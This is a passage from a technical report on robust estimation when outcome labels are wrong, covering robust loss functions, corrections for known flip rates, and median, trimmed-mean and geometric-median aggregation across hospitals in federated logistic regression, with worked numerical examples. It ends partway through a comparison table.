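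*Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities* (Hung, Jou and Huang, 2016) uses a related measure, the gamma-divergence, with a setting γ. Its formula shows that the method is generalised cross-entropy with the recalibration built in. Fitting a logistic regression by generalised cross-entropy with q = γ/(γ + 1) and dividing the log-odds by γ + 1 gives the same coefficients. The setting q = 0.7 corresponds to γ = 2.33.

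Neither family helps in the ten-hospital example. The model has two coefficients for two groups, so it can match any pair of recorded frequencies, and every proper loss is lowest when it does. The predicted risks are therefore 14% and 42%, the same as under log loss. A robust loss can improve a fit only when the model is too constrained to match all the recorded frequencies.

The three-group example in the previous section meets that condition, because a logistic curve with one coefficient has to fit three pooled risks (10.8%, 17.3% and 50%). One hospital in ten again has reversed labels.

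| Loss | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 1.0% | 9.1% | 50.0% | 2.30 |
| Log loss | 8.3% | 22.3% | 47.5% | 1.15 |
| Brier score | 6.5% | 20.5% | 49.0% | 1.31 |
| Gamma-divergence, γ = 1 | 5.7% | 19.6% | 49.5% | 1.39 |
| Gamma-divergence, γ = 2.33 | 4.4% | 17.6% | 50.0% | 1.54 |

All the robust losses improve on log loss, but even the best predicts more than four times the true risk in the lowest group. They help by giving more weight to patients with risks near 50%, where reversed labels distort the log-odds least. As γ grows, the coefficient levels off at 1.57, the step between the two upper groups in the pooled data. Increasing γ therefore does not give the right coefficients here, although Hung and colleagues argue that a large enough γ does so whatever the flip rates, when true 0s and true 1s flip equally often.

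Hung and colleagues' own simulation gave a better result. They generated samples of 500 records with true coefficients of 1, −1 and 1, and flipped 5% of the true 0s and 10% of the true 1s. At γ = 2 the average estimates were 1.01, −1.00 and 1.01. But they had standardised the inputs and set the intercept to zero, so the simulated risks centred on 50%. When an outcome is rare, few patients have risks near 50%, which leaves little reliable data for the method to favour. They also note that robustness makes the estimates less precise. When they applied the method to data on diabetes, its confidence intervals were generally wider than those of ordinary logistic regression.

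### Estimators that discount outliers

Statisticians worked on outliers in logistic regression long before machine learning researchers studied noisy labels. Daryl Pregibon proposed a modified log loss in 1982, which Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, write as follows, with L for the ordinary log loss of a record:

L if L ≤ c, and 2√(cL) − c otherwise

Above the threshold c, the loss grows with the square root of L. The recommended value is c = 1.345², or 1.81. Konstantinov and Lampert cite Pregibon for an efficiency of 95% at this value in large samples. The number 1.345 comes from Peter Huber's work on ordinary linear regression, where, according to *Enveloped Huber Regression* (2020), it gives 95% efficiency when the errors are normally distributed.

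With this threshold, the modification affects records whose recorded label had a predicted probability below 16%. An event at a predicted risk of 1% adds 3.96 to the loss instead of 4.61 and keeps 63% of its influence on the fit. This protection is mild, and the loss is still unbounded. It is also not proper, so a model that can fit each group of patients freely predicts 8.7% for a true risk of 10% and 0.6% for a true risk of 1%, even when every label is correct. The loss is no longer convex, and Konstantinov and Lampert suggest this is why it did worse than medians across sources in their tests on product reviews.

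Later estimators removed the bias on clean data. *Unified Robust Estimation* (Wang, 2020) traces one line of them from Pregibon to Bianco and Yohai in 1996, whose estimates do not exist for some datasets, and to Croux and Haesbroeck, who fixed this in 2003. Cantoni and Ronchetti's 2001 method is available in R, and *Robust semiparametric inference with missing data* (2018) sets out its equations. The method divides the difference between label and predicted risk by its standard deviation and caps the result at 1.35. For an event at a predicted risk of 1%, the uncapped value is 9.95. The method then subtracts the average that the capped values would have on clean data. This correction makes the estimates right on clean data, but it necessarily means that an event at 1% risk again has 99 times the influence of a non-event at the same risk.

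Using a robust estimator can reduce precision only slightly. *Robust estimation in generalized linear models based on the normal quantiles* (2026) compared several estimators on simulated samples of 100 records. On clean data, the Bianco–Yohai estimator had an efficiency of 0.93 relative to ordinary logistic regression, and a weighted version had 0.87. The paper's two new estimators reached 1.11 and 1.03, but their worst-case error on contaminated samples was slightly larger. Efficiency can exceed 1 because ordinary logistic regression is guaranteed to be the most precise method only in large samples.

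Trimmed likelihood goes further and removes the worst-fitting records. The developer fits the model, drops the records with the highest loss, up to a fixed share of the total, then fits it again and repeats until the selection stops changing. A tenth of the labels in the ten-hospital pool are false. If the developer trimmed the same share, starting from the true risks, the 1,000 records removed would include all 700 recorded deaths among low-risk patients, although 225 of those deaths were real. The next fit would give low-risk patients a risk of zero.

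Another approach gives every record its own shift in log-odds and penalizes the shift's size. Most shifts stay at zero, and records with large ones may have label errors. *Regularization of Case-Specific Parameters for Robustness and Efficiency* (2012) shows that for logistic regression this replaces part of the log loss curve with a straight line, so the penalty caps each record's pull on the fit. In the paper's simulations, the modified regression lost almost no efficiency, and its error grew more slowly as the number of mislabelled cases increased. Those simulations measured classification, though, and the cap can bias predicted risks. A cap of 0.2 would reduce the prediction for a true risk of 1% to 0.2%, because it would limit the pull of events but not of non-events.

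Wang shows how to fit a large class of such losses with ordinary software. The method repeatedly fits a weighted logistic regression and recalculates the weights, giving less weight to records with a higher loss. With enough data and a flexible model, Wang's guarantee is that these losses lead to the best yes-or-no decisions, but it does not extend to correct risks. The final weights show which records the method treated as outliers, so they may also help find a corrupted source. If one hospital has far more low-weight records than the others, somebody should check its labels.

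### Correcting the loss for known flip rates

Robust losses are designed for use when the rate of label errors is unknown. If the developer knows the flip rates, the model can include them. Copas did this in 1988 for labels that flip with a constant probability η. The method converts the logistic risk p to the recorded risk η + (1 − 2η)p, which is the previous section's formula with a = b = η, and applies log loss to the recorded labels. With η = 0.1, this exactly describes a pool in which one hospital in ten has reversed labels. In the two-group example, the method recovers the true risks of 5% and 40% from recorded risks of 14% and 42%, and in the three-group example it returns the true coefficient of 2.30. It succeeds where the proper robust losses failed because it uses the flip rate, which cannot be determined from the recorded labels alone in the two-group example.

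The method also limits each record's contribution to the loss. With η = 0.1, the recorded risk never falls below 10%, so no record can contribute more than 2.3. Hung and colleagues object that Copas's method gives low weight to all patients with extreme predicted risks, even those with correct labels, whereas theirs does so only where label and prediction disagree. But at the true coefficients, an event at a risk of 1% has 99 times as much influence on the fit as a non-event at the same risk under their method too.

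A second kind of correction changes the loss instead of the model. van Rooyen and colleagues give a version for equal flip rates, which they take from Natarajan and colleagues' work of 2013. With separate rates a and b, the corrected losses are

for a recorded 1: [(1 − a) l(f, 1) − b l(f, 0)] / (1 − a − b)

for a recorded 0: [(1 − b) l(f, 0) − a l(f, 1)] / (1 − a − b)

The average of each formula over the possible flips equals the loss on the true label. The correction therefore works on average with any loss, including log loss, and a model trained this way can be calibrated.

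The formulas allow the rates to differ between records. Nagaraj and colleagues describe noise models in which the rates differ between groups of people, and a developer could treat each source as a group. A hospital with correct labels has a = b = 0, so its loss is unchanged. For a hospital with reversed labels, a = b = 1, and the formulas exchange the losses for 1 and 0, which is the same as swapping the labels back. If a + b = 1, the labels contain no information about the outcome and the formulas divide by zero.

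For a hospital with the average flip rates of the German sepsis codes (b about 66%, a about 0.2%), each recorded case counts as 2.95 cases minus 1.95 non-cases. Chance variation among its few recorded cases therefore has about three times the effect. The correction is also sensitive to errors in the estimated rates. If reviewers checked 100 true cases and found that the hospital had missed 66, the 95% confidence interval for b would run from about 57% to 75%, so each recorded case could represent anywhere from 2.3 to 4 true cases.

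A model that makes wrong assumptions about label errors can perform worse than one that ignores them. Hung and colleagues tested a model that assumes most errors occur near a risk of 50%. When the simulated errors followed other patterns, it sometimes classified less accurately than ordinary logistic regression, which ignores label errors. Assuming constant error rates worked best when few labels were wrong, but not when errors were frequent and depended on the patient, as in the German sepsis codes.

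Zhang and Sabuncu point out that a Copas-style correction can fail when a neural network is flexible enough to memorise its training data. When correct labels outnumber wrong ones in each category, the corrected loss on a single record is lowest if the network gives the recorded label a probability of 1, even if that label is wrong. A logistic regression with a few coefficients cannot memorise thousands of records.

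Correct flip rates also don't identify which records are wrong. Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a source that misses 10% of those cases. Only 1% of all patients have a false label, but any patient recorded as healthy could be one of them. Nagaraj and colleagues therefore draw many plausible versions of the true labels, train a model on each, and count how often the models would be wrong about each patient. A doctor can then see which predictions depend most on uncertain labels.

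### Several labels per patient and errors in timing

Sometimes several people or rules label the same patient, for example when three radiologists read one scan. A common practice is to train on the majority vote. Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2026), in *How many labelers do you have?*, show that this spoils calibration even when no labeller is careless. They assume that each labeller says yes with a probability given by the same logistic model, independently of the others. If that probability is 30%, the majority says yes 21.6% of the time with three labellers and 9.9% of the time with nine. A model trained on the majority vote learns these lower figures. In their theory, the fitted coefficients grow roughly with the square root of the number of labellers.

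Training on all the individual labels gives calibrated predictions if the logistic model is right. If it is wrong, the majority votes that Cheng and Duchi propose have an advantage, because each added labeller still makes the direction of the coefficients more precise, which may not happen with individual labels. A developer of a risk model would usually prefer the individual labels, since calibration matters more than the yes-or-no decision. The theory fits matters of judgement, where disagreement reflects real uncertainty about the patient. It does not fit death, which has a definite answer, so frequent disagreement about it would only reveal poor records.

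Survival models, which predict when an event happens, also have to handle errors in timing, because the recorded time can be wrong even if the event is real. Some records are also censored, meaning that the patient left the study before anyone knew whether they would have the event. *Survival Analysis with Multiple Noisy Labels* (Tjandra and Wiens, 2024) addresses the case in which several labelling rules give different times for the same patient. Its method uses a reference set, a small random group of patients for whom experts have determined the true time. One model learns to predict the noisy times from all the records, and a second learns the rules' errors from the reference set. The method combines the two to estimate the true times, then recalibrates the predictions by training a third model on these estimates.

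The method was tested on the onset of sepsis in intensive care over a 24-hour period, with three definitions of sepsis as the noisy labels. Its median error was 14.5 hours, against 17.5 for the best alternative, but this is still more than half of the period. No agreed definition of sepsis exists, so the "true" times came from a combination of two further definitions. The method assumes that the same labelling rules apply throughout the dataset. Hospitals that pool their records usually label only their own patients, so a developer would have to estimate each hospital's timing errors separately.

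### True deaths that look like errors

Most of these methods ignore which source a record came from, though that is the most useful information when the errors come from one hospital. In the ten-hospital pool, the model's only input is the risk group, so it cannot distinguish the 225 real deaths among low-risk patients from the 475 false ones. Any rule that gives the false deaths less weight does the same to the real ones, and by the same amount. When the outcome is rare, this lowers the predicted risk for the patients whose deaths are most important for training the model.

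The robust losses also miss many of the errors. The reversed hospital has 1,000 false labels, but only the 475 low-risk survivors recorded as dead have labels that are unlikely under the true model. The hospital also records 300 high-risk survivors as dead and 200 high-risk deaths as survivors, and neither label is unusual at a 40% risk. The remaining 25 false labels belong to low-risk patients who died but are recorded as alive, which is the likelier label under the true model.

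Counting by hospital makes the error obvious. Each accurate hospital records 25 deaths among its 500 low-risk patients, and the reversed hospital records 475.

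## Theory: medians and trimmed means across sources

A server that combines results hospital by hospital can use the difference between 25 recorded deaths and 475. A robust aggregation rule works without anyone knowing in advance which hospital's labels are wrong.

### Coefficients, gradients or predicted risks

In one-round federated learning, each hospital sends its fitted coefficients to the server, which takes the median of the ten intercepts and the median of the ten coefficients for the high-risk group.

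Hospitals can also send gradients. Each entry of a gradient is the slope of the hospital's average loss with respect to one coefficient. The server takes the median of each entry across hospitals, moves the shared coefficients a small step against this median gradient, and sends them back. It repeats these steps until the median gradient is zero.

The ten models can also stay separate. For each new patient, all ten predict a risk and the doctor sees the median. The models can then differ in type and inputs, but someone has to maintain ten models, and no single formula describes the result.

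The table gives the typical predicted risks for the two patient groups in the ten-hospital example, where the true risks are 5% and 40%.

| What the server combines | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | 8.7% and 42.0% | 5.1% and 39.9% |
| Gradients | 14.0% and 42.0% | 5.0% and 40.3% |
| Predicted risks | 14.0% and 42.0% | 5.1% and 40.3% |

Averaging gradients or predicted risks does the same damage as pooling the records, because the hospitals are equally large and have the same mix of patients. Averaging coefficients does less damage. For low-risk patients, the reversed hospital's log-odds of +2.94 cancel one accurate hospital's −2.94, so the average across all hospitals is −2.36, a predicted risk of 8.7%.

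All three medians come within half a percentage point of the truth. When the median is taken over gradients, training stops when the model's predicted number of deaths matches the median hospital's count instead of the average. A count of 475 affects the median no more than a count of 30 would.

### The aggregation rules

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean combine sources one coefficient (or gradient entry) at a time. The median takes the middle value, or the midpoint of the two middle values if the number of sources is even. The trimmed mean drops a share β of the values at each end and averages the rest. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses both rules for gradients and the median for fitted coefficients.

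The geometric median treats each source's coefficients as one point in space and finds the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single coefficient it is the ordinary median. For several there is no general formula, but the Weiszfeld iteration finds it in steps. Starting from a point z, such as the average, it gives source k, whose coefficients are x_k, the weight

w_k = 1 / (distance from z to x_k)

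and then moves z to the weighted average of all the x_k. Sources far from the current point lose weight at every step. Suppose that nine hospitals send exactly the true coefficients and the tenth sends the same numbers with opposite signs. The estimated log-odds ratio starts at the average of 2.03, moves to 2.48 after one step and 2.53 after two, and approaches 2.54.

Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, based a federated method called RFA on this iteration. RFA sets a minimum distance so that the server never divides by zero, and it also weights each source by its number of records. In their tests, three to five steps gave a good solution. Each step is a weighted average, so RFA works with secure averaging, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the average but no individual contribution. It needs about three times the communication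 of federated averaging. RFA requires corrupted sources to follow the protocol during aggregation, which a hospital with a reversed column would do, since only its data are wrong.

Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) describe Krum in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*. Krum scores each of m sources by summing the squared distances from its update to the m − f − 2 nearest other updates, where f is the number of corrupted sources it should tolerate. The server uses the whole update from the source with the lowest score and ignores the others.

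### Why a small pull remains

Each hospital's estimate of the log-odds ratio has a standard error of √(1/25 + 1/475 + 1/200 + 1/300), or 0.22. Nine estimates scatter around the true value of 2.54, and the estimate from the hospital with reversed labels lies near −2.54. The median of the ten is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth lowest. Since the reversed hospital has the lowest value, these are the fourth and fifth lowest of the nine accurate estimates. The fifth is the median of those nine and on average equals the true value, while the fourth is on average 0.27 standard errors below it. The midpoint is therefore about 0.14 standard errors, or 0.03, too low, so the median of the ten is typically 2.51.

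The reversed hospital would shift the median by the same amount if it sent −254 instead of −2.54, because only the rank of that value affects the median. This shift is smaller than the sampling error, since the median varies by about 0.09 from one set of samples to the next.

Larger hospitals reduce the pull on the median. With 100,000 patients each, the standard error would be 0.022 and the pull 0.003, but the average would still be 2.03. Adding hospitals doesn't help if the same share is corrupted. With 100 reversed hospitals among 1,000, the median lies between the 400th and 401st of the 900 accurate estimates, again about 0.14 standard errors below the truth.

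A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end removes the reversed hospital and the accurate hospital with the highest estimate. The remaining eight estimates average 2.50. The next table extends the example to more reversed hospitals, treating the estimates as normally distributed.

| Reversed hospitals out of ten | Average | Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
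| 1 | 2.03 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 1.88 | 2.47 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.26 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 2.32 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The trimmed mean protects against as many corrupted hospitals as it drops at each end. If it drops one at each end and two hospitals have reversed labels, one of the two stays in the average and lowers the coefficient by a quarter. The median stays within a tenth of the true coefficient with up to four reversed hospitals but fails completely with five.

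### The breakdown point and the corrupted majority

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted sources that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. A single corrupted source can do this to the average. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives a breakdown point of one half for both the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean. The trimmed mean reaches one half only if it drops nearly half of the values at each end. If it drops 10% at each end, its breakdown point is about 10%.

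The breakdown point can be a poor guide to the damage from label errors, because a hospital that trains honestly on false labels usually sends coefficients of ordinary size. In the ten-hospital example, the average stays finite, but one reversed hospital still lowers it by a fifth. A rule can also be noticeably wrong when the share of corrupted hospitals is below its breakdown point, as the median is with four reversed hospitals.

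A rule that treats all sources alike cannot guarantee a correct estimate when most sources are corrupted. Suppose six hospitals send −2.54 and four send 2.54. The true value could be 2.54, with labels reversed at six hospitals, or −2.54, with labels reversed at four. The rule receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in at least one of them.

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) give a short proof of this in *Fixing by Mixing*. They require a rule to return the honest sources' value whenever those sources agree exactly. Suppose half of the sources send 0 and half send 1. The rule must return 0 if the zeros are honest and 1 if the ones are honest, but it cannot do both because its inputs are the same in either case. Information beyond the ten numbers can show which half is honest, such as a set of checked records or the medical knowledge that patients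 in the high-risk group die more often.

### How the error depends on the amount of data

Yin and colleagues worked out how quickly these rules become accurate as data accumulate. They consider m sources with n records each, of which a share α is corrupted and can send anything at all. Computer scientists call such sources Byzantine. With gradients as the messages, the distance between the fitted and the true coefficients is at most of the order of

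median: α/√n + 1/√(nm) + 1/n

trimmed mean: α/√n + 1/√(nm)

when the server trims about the right share.

An estimate from one source has a typical error of 1/√n. The term α/√n is the error caused by corrupted sources, which is a fraction of that single-source error and grows with the corrupted share α. The term 1/√(nm) is the ordinary sampling error for all nm records together. The median has an extra 1/n term because of skewness. When the sources' estimates have a longer tail on one side, their median differs from their mean even if no source is corrupted, and adding sources does not remove the difference.

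For n = 1,000, m = 10 and α = 0.1, the pull is 0.0032, the sampling error is 0.0100 and the skewness term is 0.0010. The formulas leave out constants, so only the relative sizes are meaningful. The pull is about a third of the sampling error, and the skewness term is a tenth of it. In the example, a single hospital's standard error is 0.22, or 7.1 times 1/√n, which sets the scale. Multiplying by 7.1 gives a pull of 0.02 and a sampling error of 0.07, close to the 0.03 and 0.09 found directly.

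The pull from corrupted hospitals exceeds the sampling error once their share, α, is above 1/√m, where m is the number of hospitals. That means more than three hospitals out of ten, or more than 5% of 400. The skewness term is no larger than the sampling error if each hospital has at least m records, which is nearly always true in medicine.

Yin and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the error rate α/√n + 1/√(nm) in general. A corrupted source can send a plausible value, such as 2.3, that no rule can distinguish from an uncorrupted source's estimate. A hospital with reversed labels is easier to handle because its estimate is more than twenty standard errors from the others, so an analyst could drop it and lose only a tenth of the data. The median loses some accuracy in this case because it also protects against errors that are much harder to detect.

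Earlier proofs showed only that the median was about as accurate as one honest source, which would give a hospital little reason to join. The newer result shows that the other sources' records do make the median more accurate.

The result has several conditions:

- All honest sources draw their records from the same population and hold equally many. If hospitals really differ, their estimates spread more widely, and the pull grows with that spread.
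- The expected loss must be smooth and curve upwards in every direction (strong convexity). Log loss meets this condition if the coefficients stay within fixed limits and no input duplicates another.
- For the median, the gradients need limited variance and skewness. The trimmed mean needs the stronger condition that very large gradients are exponentially rare.
- The server must choose β at least as large as α, so it needs an upper limit on the corrupted share. The error then grows with β, so dropping far too many values loosens the guarantee. The median needs no such setting.

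The guarantee for the median also requires

α + √(d log(1 + nmLD) / (m(1 − α))) + 0.47S/√n < 1/2

where d is the number of coefficients, S limits the skewness, L measures how fast gradients can change and D is the width of the allowed range of coefficients. With ten hospitals, two coefficients and LD of at least 1, the square root alone exceeds 1.4. Meeting the condition would take well over a hundred hospitals of this size. The formula is therefore a guide to how errors scale here, and the direct calculation is better evidence that the median works with ten hospitals.

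The proof for finished coefficients is even narrower because it covers only quadratic losses, such as the squared error of linear regression, and not log loss. A server can still take medians of logistic coefficients, but this theorem does not bound their error.

### A guarantee for the worst case

Allouah and colleagues later measured robustness without assuming anything about how the data arose. Take m sources, of which f are corrupted. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any values the sources send and every possible set S of m − f honest sources,

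‖F − mean of S‖² ≤ κ × (average squared distance of the sources in S from their mean)

Disagreement among the honest sources therefore limits the rule's error, and a smaller κ makes that limit tighter. If all honest sources agree exactly, the rule must return their common value.

The table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues proved, with r standing for f/(m − 2f).

| Rule | κ | One corrupted source in ten | Four corrupted sources in ten |
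|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, f dropped at each end | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 36 |
| Geometric median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.06 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.75 | 18 |
| Lower limit for any rule | r | 0.125 | 2 |

When one hospital in ten is corrupted, the median is guaranteed to lie within √5.06, or 2.25, standard deviations of the accurate hospitals' average. The typical shift was only 0.14 standard errors. The guarantee is looser because it covers every possible set of values from the accurate hospitals, including sets that normal scatter almost never produces.

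As the corrupted share falls towards zero, the trimmed mean's κ also falls to zero, but the median's does not. Suppose that five honest sources send −1, five send +1 and a single corrupted source sends +1. The honest average is 0, but the median is 1, and it would still be 1 with 500 honest sources on each side. The trimmed mean, dropping one value at each end, gives 1/9. This favours the trimmed mean when honest sources fall into distinct groups, provided that the server drops enough values.

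The coefficient κ also limits how well repeated rounds of training can do. Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the honest sources' average loss falls to at most 4κG², where G² measures how much honest gradients differ, and more rounds do not lower this bound. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) restate the same values of κ and prove that rules that meet only this definition cannot avoid such a remainder. They construct two training problems with different solutions and a robust rule that returns the same result in both, so any training method that uses the rule fails on at least one.

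Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L0, L1)-Smoothness*, use unsquared distances in the definition and obtain a remainder of 4κζ, where ζ is again the difference between honest sources. The remainder is zero if the sources are alike. In the analysis by Allouah and colleagues, however, sampling error counts as a difference, because each source's loss is computed from its own finite set of records. Ten hospitals with identical populations therefore still have a G² above zero, which shrinks as they collect more patient records.

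Allouah and colleagues propose nearest-neighbour mixing to improve the weaker rules. Before aggregating, the server replaces each source's vector with the average of the m − f vectors closest to it, including itself. This replaces κ with a value of at most 8f/(m − f) × (κ + 1). With one corrupted source in a hundred, the median's guarantee improves from about 4.1 to 0.4. With one in ten, the formula gives 5.4, which is no better than the original 5.06, so the theorem does not justify adding this step in a consortium of ten hospitals.

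### Few sources

The median across sources is reliable only when honest sources outnumber corrupted ones and their values are close together. With four sources, the median is the average of the two middle values. Mitra and colleagues point out that this equals the 25% trimmed mean, so an experiment with four sources can't distinguish the two rules.

If one of four hospitals has reversed labels, the median log-odds ratio is 2.44 on average. That is 0.10 too low, a bias three times as large as with ten hospitals, but the median is still far more accurate than the mean, which is 1.27. With three hospitals, the median is the lower of the two accurate estimates, which is 2.41 on average. With two, the median equals the mean, and the reversed hospital cancels out the accurate one.

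Krum's formal guarantee needs at least 2f + 3 sources, where f is the number of corrupted ones. Four hospitals are therefore too few even if only one is corrupted, although the server can still compute the result. Ten are enough if three are corrupted. The convergence guarantee for RFA needs far more sources. Pillutla and colleagues calculate that about 700 devices must take part in each round in an example where a quarter of the devices are corrupted. That number is feasible with mobile phones, but no hospital consortium has close to that many members.

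### Sources of unequal size

An unweighted median gives a clinic with 50 patients the same influence as a hospital with 50,000. Five small clinics with a shared coding error could determine the median even if four large hospitals hold nearly all the records. Small clinics also have noisier estimates, which spreads the estimates further apart and lets corrupted sources shift the median more.

Weighting by record count solves this but can let one large source determine the result. RFA tolerates corruption in sources that together hold less than half of the total weight, however many sources there are. If one hospital holds 55% of the records, the weighted geometric median is exactly that hospital's estimate. Reversed outcome labels there would reverse the whole model, even if nine other hospitals had accurate labels. A server could cap the weight of any one source below one half, but it would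 then make less use of the largest hospital's records.

### Rare events

Skewness becomes important when each hospital records few events. Suppose that every hospital has 500 low-risk patients with a true risk of 0.5%, an average of 2.5 deaths per hospital. Slightly more than half of the hospitals will record two deaths or fewer, so the median across many hospitals will be two, a risk of 0.4%. This estimate is a fifth too low even though every label is correct, and adding more hospitals does not fix it. Taking the median of fitted intercepts or predicted risks gives the same figure, as does taking the median of gradients in a model for these patients alone.

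A trimmed mean of the predicted risks that drops the highest and lowest tenth of hospitals settles at 0.48%. The smaller bias fits the theory of Yin and colleagues, in which the trimmed mean has no 1/n term but has a smaller term of order β/n, which the short formula omits.

Averaging the predicted risks gives the correct 0.5%. But averaging the hospitals' fitted coefficients fails, because 8% of hospitals record no deaths in this group and their log-odds are minus infinity. The median stays finite as long as fewer than half of the hospitals have infinite values. For a rare outcome, a developer who wants to use medians should therefore check the number of events at each hospital as well as the number of patients.

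### Medians that match no hospital

The coordinate-wise median can produce a model unlike any hospital's. Suppose that three blood tests all measure kidney function and usually rise together. The data then provide little evidence about how to divide the effect among them. Three hospitals might each give a coefficient of 1 to a different test and 0 to the other two. All three models add 1 to the log-odds of a patient whose three tests are all raised. But the median of each coefficient is 0, so kidney function has no effect on the combined model's predictions.

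The geometric median of these three models gives each test a coefficient of one third, which again adds 1 for that patient. The median of the predicted risks also works here, because the three models predict the same risk for the patient even though their coefficients differ. Krum avoids such mixtures by selecting one hospital's model, but its final estimate then uses only that hospital's data.

One weakness of the geometric median is that it depends on the units of the inputs. If hospitals record age in years instead of decades, the coefficient for age becomes ten times smaller, and differences in it hardly affect the distances between hospitals. Developers should therefore put all inputs on comparable scales first. The coordinate-wise median does not have this problem, because rescaling a coefficient does not change the order of the hospitals.

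The combined shift also grows with the number of coefficients. If a corrupted source moves each of d coefficients by 0.14 standard errors, the combined shift has a length of 0.14√d standard errors. This is 3 times the shift in a single coefficient for a model with nine coefficients, and 173 times for a neural network with 30,000. Zhu and colleagues show that coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means and geometric medians can all lose accuracy in this way as d grows, and that newer methods that examine all coefficients jointly can avoid much of the loss. For a logistic risk model with few inputs, the gain would be small.

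## The cost of robust aggregation when every source is clean

A consortium has to choose an aggregation rule before it knows whether any of its hospitals has bad labels. If all the labels are accurate, the median usually gives a worse model than plain averaging. The difference in performance is small when the hospitals have similar patients but can be large when they don't.

### Premium and protection

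In *Rejection of Outliers* (1960), Anscombe compared rules for discarding suspicious measurements to fire insurance. A householder choosing a policy considers the premium, the protection the policy gives in a fire, and the chance of a fire. Anscombe defined a rule's premium as the percentage increase in the estimate's variance when every measurement is sound, and its protection as the reduction in mean squared error (variance plus squared bias) when some measurements are wrong.

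Anscombe considered rules for rejecting outliers that increase the variance by 1% or 2% when the data are clean. Rounding measurements to the nearest half standard deviation also adds about 2%, which statisticians commonly accepted for convenience. For ten similar hospitals, a simple rule adds 2% when every hospital is clean. The server averages the ten estimates, discards the one furthest from the average if it is more than about three standard errors away, and repeats this with the rest. The rule removes a hospital with reversed labels, whose estimate is 20 standard errors from the average. But it reliably removes a hospital only if its error exceeds five or six standard errors, about 1.2 on the log-odds scale here. Many smaller errors stay in the average at full weight. The median limits the influence of these errors too, but it adds more variance when every hospital is clean.

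The server also needs to know the standard error. Anscombe considered three readings whose spread must be estimated from the readings themselves. At a 2% premium, the rule discards an extreme reading only if it is 82 times as far from the middle one as the other extreme is, which Anscombe called "utterly useless and absurd". A small consortium can avoid this problem because each hospital can estimate its standard error from its own records.

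### What the median costs among similar hospitals

With many sources and normally distributed estimates, the median has an efficiency of 2/π, or 64%, relative to the mean. It needs 57% more sources than the mean for the same precision, and with the same number of sources its confidence intervals are 25% wider.

The loss is smaller for ten hospitals, where the median is the midpoint of two values. Its efficiency is 72%, so the variance is 38% higher and the intervals are 18% wider. The median of ten hospitals is about as precise as the average of seven. (With nine hospitals the median is a single value, and its efficiency is only 67%.)

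In the ten-hospital example, robust aggregation raises the standard error of the log-odds ratio from 0.071 to 0.084. If the intercept is known, the 95% margin of error for a high-risk patient with a true risk of 40% grows from 3.3 to 3.9 percentage points, a difference that would affect few treatment decisions.

The median is worth its added error on clean data unless reversed labels are very rare. With clean data, it adds 0.0019 to the mean squared error of the log-odds ratio. When one hospital's labels are reversed, it reduces the error from 0.26 to about 0.01. If at most one hospital per project has reversed labels, the median has the lower expected error when reversal affects more than about one project in 130. For a trimmed mean that drops the hospitals with the highest and lowest estimates, the threshold is about one project in 950.

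These figures assume that the estimates are normally distributed. If they have longer tails, the median can be more precise than the mean even on clean data. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the median is twice as efficient as the mean when there are many sources.

### Huber-type aggregation

Li, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On Robust Aggregation for Distributed Data*, developed a rule whose loss of precision on clean data can be adjusted. Each source sends its coefficients and their estimated standard errors and correlations. The server combines the standard errors and correlations with a version of the geometric median. After a transformation that removes the correlations between coefficients, it measures how many standard errors each source's coefficients lie above or below a trial value. It caps these distances at a constant c and moves the trial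 value until their weighted sum is zero.

With no cap, the result is the average weighted by number of records. As the cap approaches zero, efficiency falls to the median's 64%. A cap of 1.345 gives 95% efficiency, and a cap of 0.98 gives 90%. The rule is also a compromise for sources of unequal size, because a source's maximum pull grows with the square root of its number of records. A hospital with 100 times as many records as a clinic has at most ten times the clinic's maximum pull.

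Li and colleagues tested the rule on simulated logistic regressions with true coefficients of 2 and 1. They used 60 to 100 servers, each holding 5,000 to 15,000 records, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. In the contaminated runs, two or three servers sent −1,000,000 for both coefficients. The table gives the results for the first coefficient with 60 servers, 5,000 records per server and c = 1.345. Its last column compares each rule's mean squared error with that of the average on clean data.

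| Rule and data | Bias | Standard deviation | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all servers clean | 0.0017 | 0.0075 | 100% |
| Huber-type, all servers clean | 0.0014 | 0.0078 | 96.1% |
| Average, two servers contaminated | −33,330 | 0.19 | almost 0% |
| Huber-type, two servers contaminated | −0.0015 | 0.0078 | 93.6% |

With clean data, efficiency was between 94.5% and 96.5% for both coefficients at the smallest and largest server sizes, close to the theoretical 95%. Li and colleagues also had the contaminated servers send their coefficients with the signs reversed, as a hospital with a reversed outcome column would, and found similar results.

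Only about 3% of the servers in these tests were contaminated, and the theory requires the number of contaminated servers to be small compared with the square root of the total number. One contaminated hospital in ten is well outside that range, so a direct calculation is more informative. The next table compares rules in the ten-hospital example, where the true log-odds ratio is 2.54.

| Rule | Extra variance when all ten are clean | Estimate with two reversed hospitals | Estimate with four reversed hospitals |
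|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0% | 1.52 | 0.51 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 5% | 1.88 | 0.63 |
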